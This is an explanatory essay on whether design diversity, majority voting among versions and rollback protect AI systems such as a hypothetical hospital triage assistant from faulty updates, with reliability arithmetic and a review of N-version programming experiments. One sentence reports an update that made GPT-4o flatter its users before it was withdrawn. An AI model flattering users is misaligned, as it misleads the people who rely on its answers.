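# Whether design diversity and rollback protect AI systems from faulty updates

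## What a faulty update is, and how diversity and rollback are meant to help

An update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its outputs. A faulty update introduces a defect that testing missed, so the system gets worse at something while people are already relying on it. Engineers have two old protections against this, both from fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that tries to keep a system working although parts of it fail. Design diversity means building several versions differently on purpose, so that they do not fail on the same inputs, and then comparing or combining their outputs. Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version. (A version is one complete, runnable form of a system, whether older, newer or separately built.)

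### What an update changes

An AI assistant looks like one thing to its users, but it is an assembly of parts, and different teams change those parts on different schedules. Take an invented example. A hospital uses an assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great mass of text how to continue a piece of writing. The assistant reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and proposes how soon a doctor should see them. One thing it must not miss is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which is rare, often fatal, and sometimes easy to mistake for a strained back. An update could make the assistant miss it through any of five parts:

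- The base model is the network as it stands after its first and longest training. What it has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A new base model may have learned from text with fewer accounts of dissection in it.
- Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or other programs rate highly. If the raters mark down needless emergency referrals, the model may learn to play down back pain.
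- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation. One new sentence asking the assistant not to alarm patients might be enough.
- The product software around the model fetches records, calls other tools and filters answers. A new limit on the length of the notes could cut off the line saying that the pain moved from the chest to the back.
- The serving stack is the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that turn model weights into answers. A bug there can spoil the calculation while the weights stay exactly as they were.

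A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in its training or release history. It covers only the base model and the post-training, so restoring one does not fix a bad prompt.

The older literature on software faults used an equally broad definition. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) defines a "design" fault as any defect in the running software that came from the process of producing it. This includes compiler errors and configuration mistakes, such as installing the wrong release of a module, but not physical damage to the stored program. By that definition, nearly everything in the list above is a design fault.

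### Regressions and inherited defects

Suppose the hospital tests the old and new versions of its assistant on 10,000 past cases, 20 of them dissections. The numbers are illustrative.

| | All 10,000 cases | The 20 dissections |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 8,900 | 4 |
| Only the new version right | 400 | 0 |
| Only the old version right | 100 | 14 |
| Both versions wrong | 600 | 2 |

The new version gets 93% of cases right, up from 90%, but it catches only 4 of the 20 dissections, while the old version caught 18. The 14 additional missed dissections lower the average by only about a seventh of a percentage point, so anyone looking at the average alone would release the update.

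The 100 cases in the third row are regressions, meaning inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. The two dissections that both versions miss point to an inherited defect, one already present in the earlier version or in the base model from which both descend. Rolling back would fix all 100 regressions, but it would also bring back the 400 mistakes that the update had repaired, and it would not help the two patients whose dissections both versions miss.

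The problem is clear in a test of 10,000 cases that counts dissections separately, but a smaller test could easily miss it. If dissections make up 2 in 1,000 arrivals, a random sample of 500 cases has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

Littlewood and colleagues argue against relying on the old version's good record, because there is no upper bound on the harm a bad fix can do. They recommend treating a changed program as new and counting only its failure-free use since the change. A program that fails on a fraction *p* of inputs has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of handling *n* independent inputs without a failure. For *p* = 1/1,000, that probability drops to 1% at about 4,600 inputs, so they require that many inputs without a failure for 99% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand. For one in ten thousand, they require about 46,000. If the hospital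 applied the one-in-a-thousand standard to dissections alone, it would need some 2.3 million arrivals to get 4,600 cases. It could use old dissection cases from its archive instead, but this only works for conditions that somebody thought to look up.

None of this is unique to AI. In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978), Randell, Lee and Treleaven reviewed the available ways of avoiding software faults, from better programming languages to formal verification, and concluded that none could guarantee that a modification would not introduce new faults. They therefore argued for tolerating design faults as well as trying to prevent them.

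### Crashes and plausible wrong answers

A crash is easier to deal with than a plausible wrong answer. If the triage assistant stops responding, the nurse notices and goes back to judging urgency unaided. But if it wrongly says, in clear prose, that the patient has probably pulled a muscle and can wait four hours, the nurse sees no sign of a fault.

Melliar-Smith (1983) observed in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, that a broken component usually does limited damage, which engineers can sometimes list in advance, whereas a design error can make a system do anything, including produce "plausible but subtly misleading results". He also noted that in many system failures, earlier test cases had already triggered the fault, but nobody had recognised the result as wrong.

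The distinction carries over to AI. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models side by side and having them agree on each output. They reject the widely used agreement methods that assume a faulty machine simply stops, because a faulty model may go on giving misleading answers. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' word for a component that can misbehave in any way whatever.)

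### Why identical copies are not enough

Early work on fault tolerance was mostly about hardware. According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft. The design, SIFT, ran the same tasks on several processors and compared the results. This works because a physical fault, such as a worn-out component, usually affects one processor at a time, so the result that differs from the others shows which processor has failed. By 1983 Melliar-Smith could cite SIFT and a sister project as evidence that the hardware problem was soluble, but defects left in the design increasingly limited reliability.

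Copying does not remove those, because every copy contains them. When all the copies receive an input that triggers the fault, they fail together.

Copies of the same software do not always fail together. Many software failures depend on the exact state of the machine, and two machines that run slightly out of step are seldom in the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of the failures that software had caused. Two copies of a language model can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually generate text partly at random. This variation helps with occasional errors, but not with a defect that makes the wrong answer the likely one. If the updated assistant misses a particular dissection four times in five (an illustrative figure), the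 majority among three copies will miss it about nine times in ten.

Design diversity is meant to protect against design faults by making the copies different. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed N-version programming, in which two or more teams write separate programs to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and a component called the voter compares their outputs and either chooses one or raises an alarm. With three versions, a majority can mask a failure by outvoting the one version that is wrong, so the system still produces the right output. With two, the voter can only detect a failure when the outputs disagree, and a person or a safe default has to deal with it.

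The teams normally work without talking to one another. Project managers may let each team choose its own methods, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes, or may force differences, for instance by prescribing different programming languages. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among the early uses. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was itself a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

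Different teams and methods should produce different programs that fail on different inputs, but only the difference in failures gives protection. Bishop distinguishes the modest assumption that separate development makes coincident failures less likely from the much stronger assumption of failure independence, under which one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another fails on it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the stronger assumption on 27 separately written programs, and the results counted against it. For AI, deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different architectures, training data and hardware, ideally from different vendors. The hospital would still have to measure whether two such assistants miss different dissections.

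### Going back to a saved state

Rollback also began as a way to handle errors during a computation. In *Rollback and Recovery Strategies for Computer Programs*, Chandy and Ramamoorthy (1972) addressed how a program can return to error-free information after an error is found. The basic method is to save the program's state from time to time and, when a check finds an error, reload the last good state and run again from there. If a passing electrical disturbance caused the error, the second attempt will probably succeed.

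The early method of rollback restored older data and ran the same program again, but if the program itself is wrong, the second attempt will probably fail too. Rollback after a faulty update therefore has to restore an older program. Melliar-Smith described a version of this for flight control. An aircraft's first programs would be simple and very thoroughly validated, and the manufacturer would later want new ones that gave a smoother ride or burned less fuel but might be less reliable. He wrote that NASA staff had suggested running the improved program first and switching to the validated one whenever a result failed a built-in check, an arrangement known as a recovery block. AI companies mostly make the switch by hand, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

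The comparison makes AI fallbacks look slightly more reliable than they are. Melliar-Smith had in mind a fallback validated at great expense, perhaps by formal proof. The usual fallback for an AI model is a validated checkpoint, one that passed a stated set of tests, and it is known to be sound only in what those tests cover.

### Four conditions

Either protection works only if someone or something detects the defect, another version lacks it, the switch to that version happens in time, and the harm done in the meantime can be reversed.

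Design diversity can expose some faults through disagreement between versions, but it misses those where the versions agree on a wrong answer. Rollback has no built-in way to detect a fault, so it depends on a monitor, a complaint or, in the hospital's case, a doctor who traces a death back to a triage decision.

Whether another version has the same defect depends on where the defect came from. The previous version of the triage assistant does not have the 14 dissection regressions, but it misses the remaining two cases, as the new version does. A separately built assistant might catch those two as well, unless its builders used the same deficient medical texts. Both assistants would then miss them, which would be a common-cause failure, where several versions fail together because of one shared source.

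The two methods differ most in timing. A voter can act before an answer leaves the system, while a rollback starts only after somebody notices the problem and decides what to do. At an illustrative 1,000 arrivals a day, the hospital sees two dissections daily. The faulty update misses 1.4 more of them each day than the old version did, so a week's delay in rolling back means about ten more patients whose dissections are missed.

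Restoring the old version does not bring those patients back to the hospital or even correct their records. Randell and colleagues made this distinction using the example of a database. Replacing the program that wrote false entries repairs the fault, but the false entries remain until someone finds and changes them.

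## Voting among versions and the arithmetic of independence

Suppose the hospital runs three versions of its triage assistant side by side. Each returns one of a fixed set of urgency levels, and the voter outputs the level that at least two versions returned, or raises an alarm if all three differ. How much safer this is than a single assistant depends on how often two versions are wrong about the same patient.

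### Two out of three

Let *p* be the probability that one version gives a wrong answer on an input picked at random. Assume for now that *p* is the same for all three versions and that their failures are independent. The vote fails when at least two versions are wrong. The probability that a particular two are wrong and the third is right is *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three ways to pick the two, which makes 3*p*²(1 − *p*). All three are wrong with probability *p*³. Adding these gives

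3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 the result is 0.000298, so the vote fails on about one input in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single version. This figure slightly overstates the danger, because two wrong versions may give different wrong answers, in which case the voter raises an alarm instead of passing on an error.

By the same formula, voting stops helping at *p* = 0.5, where the vote fails exactly as often as one version does. Above that, it fails more often. For example, three versions that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time. A hospital assistant with an excellent average can easily be wrong on half the patients in some rare group, and voting would not help those patients.

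### A shared cause

The beta-factor model is the most commonly used model of common-cause failures, according to Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*. In this model, a fraction β of each version's failures comes from a shared cause that makes every version fail at once, and the rest occur independently.

If *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both illustrative values, the shared cause makes the vote fail on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs. Each version also fails independently on 0.009 of inputs, which adds another 0.00024 by the voting formula. In total, the vote fails on about 0.00124 of inputs, roughly one-eighth the failure rate of a single version but four times the rate expected if all failures were independent.

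Most of that remainder is the shared part, which adding versions does not reduce. Using five versions instead of three would lower the failure rate from 0.00124 to 0.00101, while keeping three and halving β would lower it to 0.00077. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) finds the same kind of lower limit when one language model answers a question many times. In its worked example, if a single answer fails with probability ε and the failures have correlation ρ, the failure rate cannot fall below ρε, however many samples are added. An update that goes to all three versions on the same day can be a shared cause of failure, which is an argument for updating them one at a time.

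β is hard to estimate. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, with about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and whether different people maintain the equipment. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the part of a safety system that does the computing, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. There is little reason to expect these ranges to hold for language models that may have learned from much the same text.

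The beta-factor model also assumes that a cause of failure affects either one version or all of them. It has no term for a cause that affects two versions out of three, which is enough to decide the vote. If two of the hospital's three assistants descend from the same base model, a defect in that base model can make them outvote the third every time.

### Hard inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA showed that versions built by unconnected teams can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they doubted that a single correlation number could describe coincident errors, since the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input. They therefore assigned each input its own probability of failure.

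Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write to a given specification. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that get *x* wrong. Building a version means drawing one program at random from this population, and building two versions separately means making two independent draws. The argument then takes three short steps:

1. On a particular input *x*, the first version fails with probability θ(*x*), and so does the second. Since the draws are independent, both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
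2. In use, the input is random too. The probability that one version fails is therefore the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], and the probability that both fail is the average of the squares, E[θ²].
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is never negative and is zero only if θ is the same on practically all inputs. So two separately built versions fail together more often than independence implies unless practically all inputs are equally hard.

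Eckhardt and Lee explain the apparent paradox with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected under independence. One tail is weak evidence that the second condition holds, which makes a tail on the other coin more likely. Similarly, one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes other versions more likely to fail on it.

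With software the effect can be far larger. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. A single version then fails on 0.00599 of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.000036 of inputs, but the actual figure is 0.0025, about 70 times higher. When one version fails on an input, the other has a 42% chance of failing on it too.

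A majority vote of three helps even less. On the hard inputs, where θ = 0.5, it fails as often as a single version, so its failure rate over all inputs is still 0.0050, only a sixth lower than a single version's. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that voting delivers. That share is 17% here. It is 90% in the beta-factor example, even though the failure rate there is four times the rate predicted under independence, so the measure is best read alongside the failure rate.

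Bishop calls the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures the dependency factor. It is 70 in this example, and the hospital can calculate its own from the earlier test of 10,000 cases. The old version was wrong on 1,000 cases and the new one on 700, so if their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on 70. Both were wrong on 600, which gives a dependency factor of 8.6. This is unsurprising for two versions of the same product, but the hospital could do the same calculation for two assistants from different vendors.

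Adding versions to the vote helps as long as most programs in the population get even the hardest inputs right. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. The system needed seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

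If more than half the population of versions fails on certain inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. In another example, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose beyond that. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar limit for committees of AI systems. It also gives a rule of thumb that, at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee varies about as much as that of ten independent members.

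Testing also changes θ. Suppose the teams remove every fault that shows up on the easy 99% of inputs and none of those on the hard 1%. Each version now fails less often, on 0.5% of inputs, but when one version fails, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 42% to 50%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging improves the individual versions but may also make them more alike.

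An input can be hard for every version without being confusing to people. Bishop describes programs that output "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, so unrelated mistakes surface together. If a correct program answers "no" on a tenth of inputs, the dependency factor is about ten, however rare the mistakes are. A triage assistant could behave this way. If it overlooks the signs of dissection in a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed, the patient is still seen because of the blood pressure. The mistake matters only for patients with no other alarming sign, and a second assistant's mistake would matter for the same patients.

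The model is a weak forecasting tool. Estimating θ(*x*) for a new project would take many separately built versions, and the result is an average over all the pairs that might have been built, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues still conclude that nobody can argue that two versions which each fail once in a thousand demands make a system that fails once in a million, so someone has to measure the pair.

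### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped that assumption. If one team has to use method A and the other method B, with different languages, tools or tests, each method has its own population of likely programs and its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a given input both versions fail with probability θA(*x*)θB(*x*), and averaging over inputs gives

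P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then does better than independence predicts.

In the same example, method B also has θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere, but its hard inputs are a different 1%. On each hard region, one version fails half the time and the other almost never does. The two versions fail together on about 0.000011 of all inputs, which is less than a third of the independent prediction and less than 1/200 of the figure for two versions built by the same method. The table extends the comparison to a vote of three, adding a third method with its own separate hard 1%. In every row, a single version fails on 0.006 of inputs.

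| | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.000036 | 0.00011 |
| One method, same hard inputs | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Different methods, separate hard inputs | 0.000011 | 0.000033 |

Negative dependence does occur. Bishop reports pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs that never caused a joint failure, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way for a real project to justify assuming negative dependence in advance. They thought the two difficulty functions were more likely to be positively correlated but not identical, which would put the pair between independence and the Eckhardt and Lee result.

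Using different methods does not always help. A method that produces much worse programs can reduce reliability more than its diversity improves it. Littlewood and colleagues warn that in a vote of three, diverse methods can do worse than a single method even when all the methods are equally good on average. Suppose there are three kinds of difficult patient, each making up 1% of arrivals. Method A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, method B on kinds 2 and 3, and method C on kinds 1 and 3. Three versions built with any one method would all fail on the same 2% of arrivals. With one version from each method, two of the three are wrong on every kind of difficult patient, so the vote fails on 3%.

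### Masking an error or only detecting it

In that last case one version is right about every patient, so the system would have caught every error if it had asked the nurse whenever the three versions disagreed. Detecting a fault is much less demanding than masking it, which requires a majority of versions to be right. A pair of versions misses a fault only when both give the same wrong answer.

With *p* = 0.01 and independent failures, both versions in a pair are wrong on 0.0001 of inputs, about a third of the rate at which a vote of three fails. Bishop makes the same comparison for pairs that shut a plant down when they disagree. If the two wrong answers match in a share *s* of joint failures, the pair fails to detect the error on *s* × 0.0001 of inputs. *s* depends on how many wrong answers are possible. When the assistant can only answer "urgent" or "not urgent", two wrong answers are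 always the same, so *s* is 1. With more options *s* could be much lower, although *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The drawback of the pair is that it raises more alarms. One version is wrong and the other right on 2% of inputs, so at 1,000 arrivals a day the nurse has to settle about 20 disagreements. The vote of three settles nearly all of these without the nurse. Whether the alarms are acceptable depends on what can be done after one. A reactor can shut down, and a nurse can judge the patient unaided. An aircraft in flight cannot pause, which is why Eckhardt and Lee, who had flight control in mind, counted the loss of a majority as a failure whether or not it was detected.

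A hospital can also choose a rule between these extremes, because missing a dissection is much worse than seeing a patient with a strained back too early. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three versions misses 10% of dissections and wrongly flags 2% of other patients, with independent errors. A majority vote misses 2.8% of dissections and raises about one false alarm a day. If a single flag is enough to call the doctor, the system misses only 0.1% of dissections but raises about 59 false alarms a day.

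Dependence between the versions' errors can change which voting rule is best. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a dissection that one version misses is likely to be missed by the others, so the single-flag rule catches fewer additional cases than this sum suggests. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) accounts for such dependence in choosing the threshold. Its model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models, selects different thresholds depending on the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a case.

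### Comparing the answers

All of this arithmetic holds only if the voter can tell whether two answers agree, which can go wrong even with numbers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* lists the fuzziness of floating-point arithmetic among the practical problems. Two correct programs may calculate 7.999 and 8.001 because they round differently, and if the system is meant to act once the value reaches 8, they give opposite instructions.

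Voting on free text is much harder. One assistant writes "probably a muscle strain, can wait four hours" and another writes "musculoskeletal pain, routine queue". A voter that compares the wording finds a disagreement and calls the nurse unnecessarily. If it compares meanings instead, it has to decide which differences matter, and it will probably need its own language model to do that. That model can make mistakes too, possibly the same ones as the assistants. If it learned from the same deficient medical texts, it may treat a mention of tearing pain as a harmless difference in style. One advantage of open answers is that wrong ones can differ from one another. If two of five versions give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer has the most votes, though not a majority.

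The usual solution is to have the versions fill in fixed fields. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, did this with three language models that read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for a substance. Their voter considered each code separately and kept those that at least two models had reported. If one model left out one code and another model left out a different one, both codes still got two votes, so the final list could be right even though two of the three lists were wrong. However, with three or more fields, voting by field can produce a combination that none of the versions proposed.

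In about ten runs on each of nine substances, the weakest model failed on 30 of 90 runs, the middle one on 7 of 87 and the best one on none. The vote among the three failed on 1 of 90. Voting protected against choosing the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best. Because there were only nine substances, the runs amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests. The voting formula assumes versions of equal quality, but two weak versions can outvote a strong one.

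### When the voter fails

The voter is software as well, with its own updates and its own defects. If it fails with probability *v*, and the versions defeat the vote with probability *F*, the whole system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*F*.

This total never falls below *v*, however many versions the hospital adds. In the beta-factor example, where *F* was 0.00124, a voter that fails once in a thousand inputs raises the total to 0.00224, and one that fails once in a hundred makes the arrangement worse than a single version with no voter. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model if their voter failed on 5% of demands.

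A short program can compare a few hazard codes, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Judging whether two paragraphs of medical advice mean the same thing requires a longer program that is harder to test, so *v* could easily be larger than *F*. The hospital can have a nurse resolve disagreements instead of the voter, but Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the reviewer then becomes another component with its own failure probability.

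## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail separately

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately built versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It doesn't predict how much more often, so researchers have to measure that by running many versions of one program on the same inputs. They have done this several times with versions written by human programmers, and in 2026 two groups did it with versions written by AI systems. All the versions tested were programs, whereas the hospital's versions would be AI models serving as triage assistants, so the results apply to the hospital only by analogy.

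### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program was a simplified part of an anti-missile system. It takes up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used Pascal but chose their own methods, and they were told not to discuss the project with one another.

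Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of cases for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

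Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independence would predict about 127, according to Shape of Code's recount. Knight and Leveson calculated the gap as 100.51 standard deviations, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The excess is far larger for failures shared by three or more programs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail on the same case less than once in the whole experiment. This happened on 704 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed.

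Shared teaching does not explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Experience did not help much. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

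Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One shared fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

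Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

Voting would still have helped a good deal. A single program failed 702 times in a million on average. Based on the counts of joint failures, a vote of three would have failed about 37 times in a million, averaged over all 2,925 possible combinations. One very bad program accounts for half of all single-program failures, but even without it voting would have reduced failures at least eightfold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that reliability may fall short of predictions that assume independence, and they said their result might not extend to other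 programs. They advised against using N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Almost five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

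The critics thought the programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only determined which programs entered the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Avizienis and his student John Kelly, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult cases. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cited a study, co-written by Leveson, of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggested that people who design tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

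Avizienis's group had also obtained a different result in an experiment where six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published papers gave no sign that the group had tested for such shared failures. They added that the 64-page flight-control specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs were too similar for a comparison between them to reveal much.

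Another objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that a vote produces a wrong result only when a majority gives the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson had counted any case in which a majority failed, and they replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Which definition of failure fits depends on whether the system can safely stop when its programs disagree.

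The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, since the critics had no failure data that contradicted the experiment. It does not settle whether a stricter development process would lead to fewer joint failures. Knight and Leveson said only a controlled comparison could show this, and nobody had run one.

### Later studies with human programmers

In 1985, NASA sponsored a larger project in which twenty teams at four universities wrote software for an aircraft navigation instrument. The instrument estimates acceleration from eight sensors and has to keep working when some fail. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that the group, which included Kelly as a co-author, reached the same conclusion about independence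 as they had. Their reply gives a failure rate of 0.006 for a single version and 0.0002 for a vote of three, a thirtyfold improvement.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, found that conceptually unrelated errors in these twenty programs also caused joint failures. This supports Knight and Leveson's argument that counting identical faults is not enough. Walker and Caglayan also found that recovery blocks, which switch to another version when a result fails a check, improved reliability more than voting did, as long as the check failed independently of the programs.

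Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote software for the same instrument. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) that only four of the 34 versions failed any of 100,000 random tests. Two versions failed the same test 57 times, and no test was failed by three.

From these figures Cai and colleagues calculated that a vote among three versions was about 15,000 times more reliable than a single version. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, but counted each failing pair only once, although it belongs to 32 of those groups. Counting it in all 32 lowers the improvement to about 460 times, which is still the largest in any of these experiments. Their more cautious estimate of 900 to 20,000 times contains the same error.

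The Hong Kong results are also the closest to independence. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure counts would predict about 63 joint failures, and there were 57. However, the pairs differed widely. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, about three times as often as independence predicts. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although independence predicts about 17 joint failures, because their faults appeared under different combinations of sensor failures. Littlewood and Miller's model allows this kind of negative dependence.

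No experiment of this size can support the most ambitious reliability claims. In practice, US aviation rules allow a critical aircraft system no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is this low.

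### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

The expense of writing a program many times kept N-version programming rare. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code largely on their own, have made writing many versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used such agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification.

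They combined five agent systems with 23 language models in all and asked each combination to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random cases. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong outputs.

In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115.36 expected under independence, a gap of 29 standard deviations. Using different languages gave little protection. Within each of the three languages there were 419 joint failures, compared with about 24 expected under independence for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Using different agents did not help much either. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems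 for which a correlation could be calculated, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. For example, the smallest circle around (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5, while their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

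A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million would pass all 200 random admission tests about 92% of the time.

### One bad version and one shared mistake

Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible votes of three among the 48 programs. The mean number of failures dropped from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a vote, and 11,844 of the votes never failed. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the improvement is smaller than in the experiments with human programmers, as the table of mean failures per million tests shows. For Knight and Leveson and for Cai and colleagues, the figure for a vote of three is calculated from the published counts of joint failures.

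| Experiment | Versions | One version | Vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 702 | 37 | 19 times |
| NASA, Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | about 6,000 | about 200 | 30 times |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 1,390 | 3 | 460 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Even the threefold improvement comes mostly from one program. The worst of the 48 failed 10,469 times, about 56% of all single-program failures. The other 47 failed about 173 times each on average.

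The published totals make it possible to separate the effects. They fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and if the worst program shares none of its failures with any other. The reduction in mean failures then breaks down as follows:

| Source of failures | One version | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The worst program | 218 | 0 |
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
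| All other failures | 12 | less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed every failure of the one bad program but only a sixth of those caused by the shared mistake. Without the worst program in the pool, a vote of three would have reduced the mean from 173 to about 136, or by only a fifth.

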